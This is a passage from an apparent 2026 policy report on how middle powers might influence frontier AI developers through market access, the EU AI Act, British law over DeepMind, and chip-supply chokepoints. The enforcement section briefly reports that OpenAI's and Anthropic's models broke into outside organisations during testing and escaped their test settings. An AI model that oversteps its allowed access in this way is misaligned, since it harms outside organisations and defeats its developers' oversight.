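Meta did carry out a similar threat in Canada. The Online News Act of June 2023 required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news, and on 1 August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google threatened to remove news from its search engine there, but agreed in November to pay publishers C$100 million a year, less than the C$172 million the government had estimated Google would owe under its draft rules.

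The difference arose because Meta depended less on news. It said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, whereas a search engine that cannot find news is much less useful. Both changes were local and neither involved an AI model. But Meta's response showed that a company can give up one feature in one country and keep the rest of its business there. An AI developer could do the same by withholding only its newest model.

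### Sexualised images from Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue.

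X had already restricted image generation in replies to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users worldwide, but X said it would block the generation of such images only in countries where they were illegal.

Foreign governments probably deserve much of the credit for X's restrictions, because two countries had blocked the chatbot and Britain was threatening a large fine. But X also faced widespread public anger, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the same day as X's second set of restrictions. The governments acted within days of each other, so it makes sense to credit them as a group.

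Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within about three weeks. Reuters journalists who tested it afterwards still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. X had restricted the product, but there is no public evidence that xAI changed how it trained the model. The effect on the law may last longer. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

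### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating model development. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test and secure them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

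In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. It must also report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five.

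Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories. Developers that did not sign must still obey the Act, but Schwab and colleagues note that the code's more detailed commitments bind only its signatories. A 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to everyone.

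### What changed in the safety documents

The best evidence that the code changed a published safety policy comes from Google DeepMind. The code names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. In September 2025, two months after the code was published, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which applies worldwide. Google attributed the addition to its own research, so the code may only have made it happen sooner.

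xAI published a full risk framework in August 2025, about three weeks after it said it would sign. But it had already promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and had missed its own deadline that May. The code may have got xAI to keep a promise that it was neglecting.

Elsewhere the code mostly turned existing practice into a formal commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety frameworks in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 has also required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, so the EU deserves only part of the credit for later versions. Developers' reports to the AI Office would be more revealing, but developers do not have to publish them in full.

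The prospect of enforcement may have helped the EU get access to models. While the Commission was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would "ensure to receive" access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic made its short-lived offer of access in June, before those powers began. OpenAI had faced less pressure when it offered the Commission a model, which suggests that goodwill and competition between the two companies also mattered.

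### Enforcement after August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models too, and the Commission refused.

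In July, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. But according to Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both developers had informed them before going public. If so, the Commission was at least getting information before the public did, as the Act was meant to ensure.

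On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed in an interview that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). In September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

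Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. One article of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Another requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may come from "the development" of those models as well as their sale and use. If the exemption prevails, the EU will have little power over what happens inside a laboratory before release, but if the second article does, a developer may have to change how it tests models in California in order to sell them in Europe.

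*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Both have tightened their testing since July, but they had strong reasons of their own to do so, and American officials were also watching. An order to change a model or a testing procedure would be much better evidence of European influence than the EU's requests so far.

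### American retaliation

Canada has already backed down once over a digital law under US pressure. Its digital services tax was set at 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, backdated to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. Canada's budget watchdog had expected it to raise about C$7 billion over five years, far less than Canada could lose in a trade war with the United States, its largest export market. The tax had not led any company to change its products or AI models, in Canada or elsewhere.

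Retaliation does not always work. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. The American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in April 2025, but the Commission finished it anyway and most of the leading American developers signed.

The US government has since put more pressure on Europe. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that had digital taxes or regulations. That December his trade office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions, and the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws. Soares reports that when the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of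 "a very big price".

The Commission still sent its requests to AI developers a month later, so fear of retaliation has not stopped enforcement altogether. But answering questions places little burden on a developer, so an order to withdraw a model or pay a large fine would be a better test of Leicht's prediction that developers will enlist the US government against burdensome rules.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

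South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. These duties apply to models that reach a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and meet other criteria, such as a serious potential effect on people's safety or rights. When the law took effect, Korean officials said no model yet met all the criteria. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

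Schwab and colleagues found that, on paper, only the EU and South Korea impose binding, economy-wide duties on model providers to assess risks. They are also the only two that can bring a model under their rules because of its capabilities or by designating it.

South Korea's penalties are much weaker than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI earned that much about every half-minute. Paying the fine would cost less than almost any change to a model, so the law depends on developers' goodwill and their wish to avoid bad publicity. South Korea could make stronger threats because it is a large market for OpenAI, which said in 2025 that only the United States had more paying ChatGPT subscribers. But in a trade statement that November, South Korea promised the United States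 that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most middle powers have not tried to use their markets this way. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in force or under discussion in twenty jurisdictions by 30 July 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of four subjects: systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya had rules on all four subjects, but none in binding law. South Africa had no relevant rules after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

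The binding rules mostly apply to online platforms, businesses that use AI and other companies that governments already supervised. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Of the provisions on assessing systemic risk, 46% assign the assessment to a public authority, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the results with a named authority. A government can learn about a model from these assessments, but they give the developer no reason to change it.

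Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place legal duties on providers. Acting alone, each country would have less leverage than Canada, but several could make the same demand. One set of tests could satisfy them all, so the cost of complying would barely rise as more countries joined. If five markets each worth as much to OpenAI as Canada acted together, they would put $1.5 billion a year at risk instead of $300 million. A 6% chance of the threat being carried out would then be enough to justify spending $90 million on testing.

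## Legal power over research sites, and the supply of researchers

A host state can give orders to a developer's researchers and managers because they live and work within reach of its police and courts. Britain probably has more of this authority than any other middle power because it hosts Google DeepMind. But most of the operations that such an order would need to stop are in the United States.

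### What Google has in London

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, Google's main family of models, and had about 6,000 staff in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*.

The British company at its centre, DeepMind Technologies Limited, owns very little. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that it sold £1.3 billion of research to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, and spent about £1 billion on staff and related costs, though other Alphabet companies employ those staff. Its only physical assets were furniture and fittings worth £176,000. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy, an average of less than one megawatt, far too little to train a frontier model. Google does not publish where it trains each Gemini model or stores the weights, but most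 of its large data centres are in the United States.

Authority over Gemini has moved to California too. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the laboratory and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini and reports to Google's chief executive, according to Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. Three DeepMind engineers quoted in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) described a shift of power away from London. Google disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

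### What British law can reach

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister review a deal that gives someone control of a company or asset, if the deal may endanger national security. The minister normally has up to five years to do so. The Act covers only deals made since November 2020, so it does not apply to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. The British government made no formal statement about that sale at the time, according to the AI Now Institute.

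The Act might still apply to a future reorganisation. It covers algorithms, source code and trade secrets used in Britain, so ministers could perhaps review a transfer of those assets from the British company to a Californian one. In 2024 they used the Act to order a Chinese-backed investor to sell its 80.2% stake in a British chip company three years after the purchase, and the High Court upheld the order, according to BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026). But ministers had blocked only eight deals by September 2026, and the Act gives them no power over research that involves no change of control.

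Data protection law applies more directly to training. It covers personal data that a company processes as part of the activities of a British office, even if the computers are abroad. The regulator can order the company to stop processing the data and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. If London staff help to train Gemini on personal data, the regulator could try to intervene, but it would need a privacy reason, and Google could argue that its Californian company is responsible for the training. In its best-known case involving DeepMind, in 2017, the regulator found that the London hospital trust that supplied DeepMind with the records of 1.6 million patients had broken the law. It required the trust, not DeepMind, to make changes.

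Company law lets ministers ask a court to close a company in the public interest, but it does not let them direct the company's research. If DeepMind Technologies were closed, its researchers would still be employed by Alphabet.

Employment law gives power to staff rather than to the government. In May 2026 some of Google's London employees began a campaign for union recognition because of a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Nolan reports that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A British tribunal can impose recognition, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A strike against a defence contract might also lack legal protection, which mainly covers disputes about jobs and working conditions.

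Export controls are the nearest British equivalent to the letter that cut off Fable and Mythos in June. Ministers can require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, including electronically. If they added AI training methods to the list of controlled technologies, researchers in London would need permission to share them with colleagues in California, though Google would keep everything it already had there.

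In a sudden crisis, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that can requisition property in Britain. These regulations last up to 30 days, and ministers did not use them even during the Covid pandemic. Parliament can also pass a new law in a day, as it did in April 2025 to let ministers direct British Steel, which had a Chinese owner, to keep its blast furnaces running.

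### An order to stop a training run

Suppose AISI warns ministers that a Gemini model still in training could help people make a pandemic virus. Training is under way in data centres in Iowa and Oklahoma and has six weeks left. No existing British law clearly lets a minister stop it, so Parliament passes a new one in a day, as it did for steel. The law applies to anyone working in Britain and any company doing business there.

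Ministers first serve the order on DeepMind Technologies, but the company has no employees it could tell to stop work and no chips it could switch off. They therefore serve it on the London staff, the Alphabet company that employs them, and Google.

The order is enforceable in London, where engineers who continue with the run risk prosecution, managers have to comply, and the police can enter the offices. Kavukcuoglu and the rest of the team in Mountain View don't face enforcement unless they travel to Britain.

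The chips in Iowa and Oklahoma keep running. Google closes the London staff's accounts, partly to protect the staff from prosecution, and gives their tasks to colleagues in California. This might delay the training run by days or weeks if only people in London understand some part of it. If the order stayed in force, losing the London researchers would probably hurt later models more than this one.

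Although American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, a British court could still fine Google and seize its British assets. British businesses spend more than £10 billion a year on Google search advertising, according to Britain's competition regulator. A credible threat to that revenue might persuade Google to pause for a few weeks. But Britain could make the same threat even if DeepMind had no London office.

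The US government could then order Google to continue, and Google would probably obey, since most of its chips are in the United States. The government could also impose tariffs or again ask developers to withhold new models from AISI.

A country that tries to make a foreign company change a product worldwide may change it only at home, as happened in Britain's dispute with Apple. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. Rather than weaken its strongest backup encryption worldwide, Apple withdrew it from British users, whose backups became less secure. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and press reports that autumn described a new order limited to British users.

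Taking over DeepMind would not solve the problem. A reader of an essay by the research group Forethought called this a "nuclear option" open to Britain because DeepMind is still a UK-registered company. Based on the 2024 figures, Britain would get furniture, contracts to do research for Google, perhaps some patents, and a £459 million claim on other Alphabet companies. The staff would still work for Alphabet, and training would continue in America. Google would still have the model weights even if officials seized a copy in London.

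Britain would have a better chance of enforcing a duty to disclose than a halt. Google's London researchers use unreleased models and see the results of internal tests. A law could require their employer to report serious dangers to AISI, and protect staff who reported them directly. The law would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which rules on sales miss. Google could respond by showing its London staff less, but that would make them less useful to the company. Washington could also forbid disclosure, though it would have less reason to object to a confidential report than to a halt.

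### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

British politicians have tested a much milder form of pressure on Google. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Twenty-two days later it published a short model card, a document on how a developer built and tested a model, and on 28 April it added details of specific tests. The card mentioned outside testers but did not name them. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to publish risk assessments and explain governments' role in testing.

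On 29 August PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust". Sixty politicians backed the campaign group's letter when it came out, and it now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when. Its director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

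The complaint drew some information from Google, which had not previously answered questions about whether governments had tested the model. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after the release. It also named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It denied breaking its commitments, as *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also reports.

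Google was quicker with its next major model, publishing the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) in November, the same month it released the model. The report described tests by outside groups without naming them, though Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies in December. By the following spring, Google was disclosing less again. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

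The letter is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Google had signed the EU's code of practice that summer, and California passed its own reporting law in September. The politicians also had nothing to threaten Google with, since Britain had no law requiring safety reports and the government did not propose one in response.

In December 2025 the UK government got Google to promise AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The promise is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which is voluntary and not legally binding. Although the title names Google DeepMind, the other party is Google LLC of Mountain View.

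### Other research sites, and Britain's approach to Anthropic

Google DeepMind also recruits for offices in Zurich, Paris, Toronto and Tokyo. Their host states face the same obstacle as Britain, usually with fewer senior staff within their legal reach. Such offices can also lose importance quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a Zurich office built around three researchers it had hired from DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about six months later. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has two offices, one in Tel Aviv and one in California.

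France has also benefited from its research sites through Mistral, whose three founders had worked at the Paris laboratories of DeepMind and Meta. The French government has far more authority over Mistral than over either of those companies, although Mistral is well behind the frontier.

Governments compete for these offices. In April 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, British officials drew up proposals to attract more of the company's business, including a larger London office and a second stock-market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Within about a week, Anthropic announced a larger site to replace or add to an office with 200 employees, according to DIGIT. A company rarely finds premises in a week, so it had probably planned the expansion already. PYMNTS reported that one person familiar with the talks called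 the second listing aspirational and unlikely.

The expansion gave Britain no visible protection when Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, or when AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in September.

### Supplying researchers and controlling them

The think tank MacroPolo made the last detailed count of leading AI researchers by origin, using data from 2022, before most of the current boom. It counted researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American developers therefore depend heavily on people educated elsewhere.

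That supply may be weakening. Stanford HAI's 2026 index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the latest year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the country. The H-1B is the usual visa for skilled workers. The fee cannot explain a decline that began years earlier. Frontier developers can easily afford it for researchers they badly want, so it matters more to universities and small companies, where many researchers start.

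Educating researchers gives a country little control over what they later build. Canada funded Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto when the field was unfashionable. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Ilya Sutskever, one of his students, later co-founded OpenAI. Canadian funding very likely made frontier AI arrive sooner, but it gave Canada no leverage, because by the time OpenAI mattered, Canada had nothing left to withhold. A democracy can't order its emigrants home, and few would give up their careers to support a negotiating position.

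A middle power can try to attract AI researchers. In 2025 Britain set up a £54 million fund to bring in researchers from all fields, and Canada announced a C$1.7 billion programme. That summer Meta reportedly offered some individual AI researchers more than $100 million each, so governments can't compete on salary. They can offer quick visas, compute and a place where researchers want to live. Even then, a frontier developer that loses a few people can usually replace them, and may be able to employ them in their new country.

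Attracting founders could change more, because a middle power can become their company's home state. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion and is worth $5.1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If the company reached the frontier, Britain could give it orders directly, unless an American company bought it first. Most DeepMind alumni who founded companies have done so elsewhere, though. AI Tech Connect, a minor industry site, counts 70 of these founders in the United States and 28 in Britain.

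### Whether pressure drives laboratories away

Governments hesitate to put pressure on a laboratory because it might leave the country. Google's reorganisation shows that control over a laboratory's work can move abroad even when its researchers stay. Google had commercial reasons for the change, including missed release dates and weak coding models. Britain had imposed no special duties on DeepMind. This restraint may have helped to keep the jobs in London, but it did not keep control of Gemini there.

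The risk that a company would leave depends on what the government demands. Suppose a duty to report dangerous test results cost Google £20 million a year, or about 2% of DeepMind Technologies' annual staff and related costs. Moving thousands of people would cost far more, since many would resign rather than go. Britain could reduce the risk further by applying the duty to every developer that sells models there, so that a company could not escape it by closing its London laboratory.

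If Britain had the power to halt research, Google could escape it without closing its London office by making sure that no training run depended on anyone there. An order to halt research would probably work at most once, and Google might start moving the essential roles abroad as soon as Parliament debated the law.

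## Withholding chip-making supplies, alone and together

A British order could not switch off Google's chips in Iowa, but most AI chips contain South Korean memory and come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch and Japanese machines. Several middle powers therefore control a chokepoint, a supply-chain step with so few suppliers that withholding their goods stops the later steps. None is known to have used one to change what an American developer builds. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales to China, mostly because the US government wanted them to.

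### Five products with few suppliers

Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* why no other company has matched ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. A laser strikes 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice, to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The light source alone has over 450,000 parts, and only the German firm Zeiss can make the mirrors. Chip-makers also use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and ASML's only rival in making the most advanced of these is Japan's Nikon.

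| Product | Main suppliers | Their share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
| Photoresists | Several Japanese firms | about 70% | American, German and South Korean firms |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about 90% | Smaller Asian firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | about 79% | Micron (United States) |
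| Contract chip-making | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 70%, and almost all leading AI chips | Samsung, Intel |

The memory figure is Counterpoint Research's estimate and the TSMC figure is TrendForce's. Both are for mid-2025 and may have changed since.

*Countering China's weaponisation of its manufacturing dominance*, an essay on Western leverage over China, separates products that a single country can cut off, such as EUV machines and photoresists, from those that give leverage only if allies coordinate. It puts chip fabrication and most equipment in the second group. Memory also belongs in that group when the target is the United States, which has its own memory maker, Micron.

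### From an export ban to a delayed model

Suppose South Korea bans exports of high-bandwidth memory on 1 January. The dates below are rough estimates that assume chip-makers hold about two months of stock and servers take another two or three months to reach a data centre.

- January and February: chip-makers use up their stocks. No laboratory has less compute than it expected.
- March: the stocks run out. Micron sells to the highest bidders, and production of AI chips falls by about four-fifths.
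- April and May: data centres receive the last servers that manufacturers built before the shortage.
- June onwards: deliveries of new chips fall by about four-fifths. The chips already in data centres keep running.

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a laboratory growing at that rate would have planned to double its compute between the start of June and the end of December. If it received only a fifth of the new chips, it would finish the year with about 60% of the compute it had planned. It could reduce the effect on training by outbidding smaller rivals for chips or by moving chips from serving customers to training. A laboratory would notice the shortage about five months after the ban, and its first delayed model might come after about a year.

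A ban on new EUV machines would take longer to have any effect. A machine needs about six months of installation and tuning, its first wafers spend three or four months in the factory, and packaging and installing the chips takes two or three more. A laboratory would therefore not be short of chips for about a year. Even then the shortage would be modest. ASML had shipped roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and estimates of its yearly output range from about 40, in guywj's *The Limits of Leverage*, to about 70, from Dylan. Losing a year of deliveries would leave chip-makers with perhaps 12% to 19% less EUV capacity than they had planned, and they could prioritize AI chips over phone chips.

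The Netherlands could do more damage by withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts. Dylan notes that the engineers work at customers' factories and that some repairs require skills learned only through experience. Machines would start to fail within weeks or months, but the same factories make chips for phones, cars and hospitals, so the failures would also disrupt those supplies, including in the Netherlands.

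A Taiwanese ban on exporting finished AI chips would work fastest, perhaps within two or three months. It is also the least likely, because Taiwan depends on the United States for help against a Chinese invasion.

Buyers would start looking for substitutes immediately. Canon has spent years developing a technique that stamps patterns onto silicon, but the stamps wear out too quickly for it to replace EUV at the frontier. Replacing whole supply chains would probably take the "handful of years" that Amadori and colleagues allowed in their AI Scenarios paper.

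Buyers can find substitutes sooner when the products are simpler. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks, bought some photoresist through Belgium and kept their factories running, though Japan also kept granting some licences. South Korea then spent heavily on domestic suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after South Korea proposed a settlement of the dispute.

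### Why the threat is hard to believe

American developers would lose an enormous amount if any of these countries cut off supplies, so L in the earlier inequality is large. But the country making the threat would also lose a great deal, which keeps p, the chance that it carries out the threat, close to zero.

*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes how much of ASML's business lies outside Europe. ASML's revenue was over €32 billion in 2025, and less than 1% of it came from European customers. An ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source in every EUV machine. The company also makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

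These American parts give Washington legal power over Dutch machines. Under its foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can control goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology or software. Washington can use the rule to stop ASML from selling a machine to China, but not to make it deliver one to Taiwan. If the Dutch government cut off TSMC, an American ban on light sources would only worsen the shortage for American developers. Dylan calls the likely result "mutually assured destruction at best". The United States would do better to retaliate in other ways, such as with financial restrictions.

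The lost sales alone would be a strong deterrent. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that ASML sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made a profit of €5 billion. ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, so stopping sales to customers outside China would cost it about €9 billion a quarter. ASML also learns how to improve its machines by working with its leading customers, so a long ban would damage the technical lead that makes the threat possible. guywj adds that Western governments have little practice getting private companies to take part in this kind of pressure.

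Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes the opposing view, arguing that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest over chips. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Pax Silica as evidence that Washington cannot build military-grade AI alone. Both are right that the United States depends on its allies, but that dependence doesn't seem to have worried American officials much. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their talks on export controls, and none of the Americans named Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They mostly said that the Biden administration valued its alliances. But the Dutch apparently never threatened to withhold machines, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat.

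Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the superpower cannot easily replace the product, would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and cannot force the middle power to give in by escalating. The second condition is too strict, because a state can rationally carry out a threat that hurts it more than its target if backing down would be even worse. A government that cared only about trade would almost never be in that position, but one that believed the next AI model could end its country's independence might be.

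### Controls on sales to China

The Netherlands first restricted ASML's sales to China in 2019, when it withdrew the licence to export EUV machines there after Mark Rutte, then prime minister, visited the White House. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own sales of chip-making equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. The United States and the Netherlands reached an unpublished deal in January 2023. That summer Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands announced controls on ASML's most advanced DUV machines.

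Dutch licences allowed ASML to keep shipping to China until January 2024. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials complained, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to older Dutch machines. The Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024, which returned licensing to the Dutch government.

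The Dutch got less in return than it first appears. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, described the October 2022 restrictions on American companies as a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. But according to Dylan's interviews, Washington would not have imposed them unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip-making, and the slow timetable for the Dutch controls was part of the original deal. ASML gained from the additional shipments, though they lasted only months.

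The controls affected frontier development by leaving Chinese developers with fewer good chips. But the Dutch and Japanese governments deserve only a little of the credit or blame, because Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule if they had refused. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Their cooperation probably made the controls easier to enforce.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares these controls with CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's controls grew, which weakened enforcement, encouraged members to break ranks and caused disputes between allies.

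The current controls seem to be growing in the same way. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, Washington would have to extend its rules to any machine with even one American part. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, JPMorgan expects ASML to lose about 10% of its 2028 revenue, and supporters in Congress want to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill before the holidays.

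The Dutch have responded to the bill by lobbying against it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against it and told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a threat to withhold EUV machines from American customers or their suppliers. If the Dutch won't make that threat to protect their most valuable company, they are very unlikely to make it to get a safety test added in California.

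Some middle powers have restricted chip supplies without US encouragement, but their targets were not superpowers. Japan restricted supplies to South Korea in 2019. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, when South Africa agreed to talk.

### How China retaliated over Nexperia

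A week after Taiwan's announcement, the Netherlands intervened in a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China quickly retaliated. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen and owned by China's Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within a week, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive.

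On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of the company's chips. Nexperia's Dutch side later stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese factory, so each half lacked what the other made. By the end of October Honda had cut production in North America, and other carmakers were warning of stoppages.

Talks between the superpowers eased the dispute. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and China began to exempt some exports from the ban soon afterwards. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

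The Dutch did not lose everything, since the court's decisions stayed in force and China had started to relax its ban first. But China's retaliation, R in the inequality, came after only four days and fell largely on carmakers in other countries, whose governments then wanted the dispute to end. A middle power that used a chokepoint against the United States might face the same pressure from friendly governments.

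Even this intervention involved the United States. Wingtech was on a US trade blacklist, which Washington extended to its subsidiaries the day before Karremans acted. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid the restrictions. guywj cites the dispute as evidence that having a useful company can expose a country to more coercion.

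### A treaty without the superpowers

If one country is too weak to withhold supplies alone, several might do it together. In 2025 Amadori and co-authors, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, published the most detailed plan for doing this, with the aim of stopping anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They argue that the alternative for most middle powers is the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it will respect their sovereignty if it wins the AI race.

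The plan would work alongside a set of limits and inspections like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but other countries would start it and press the United States and China to join.

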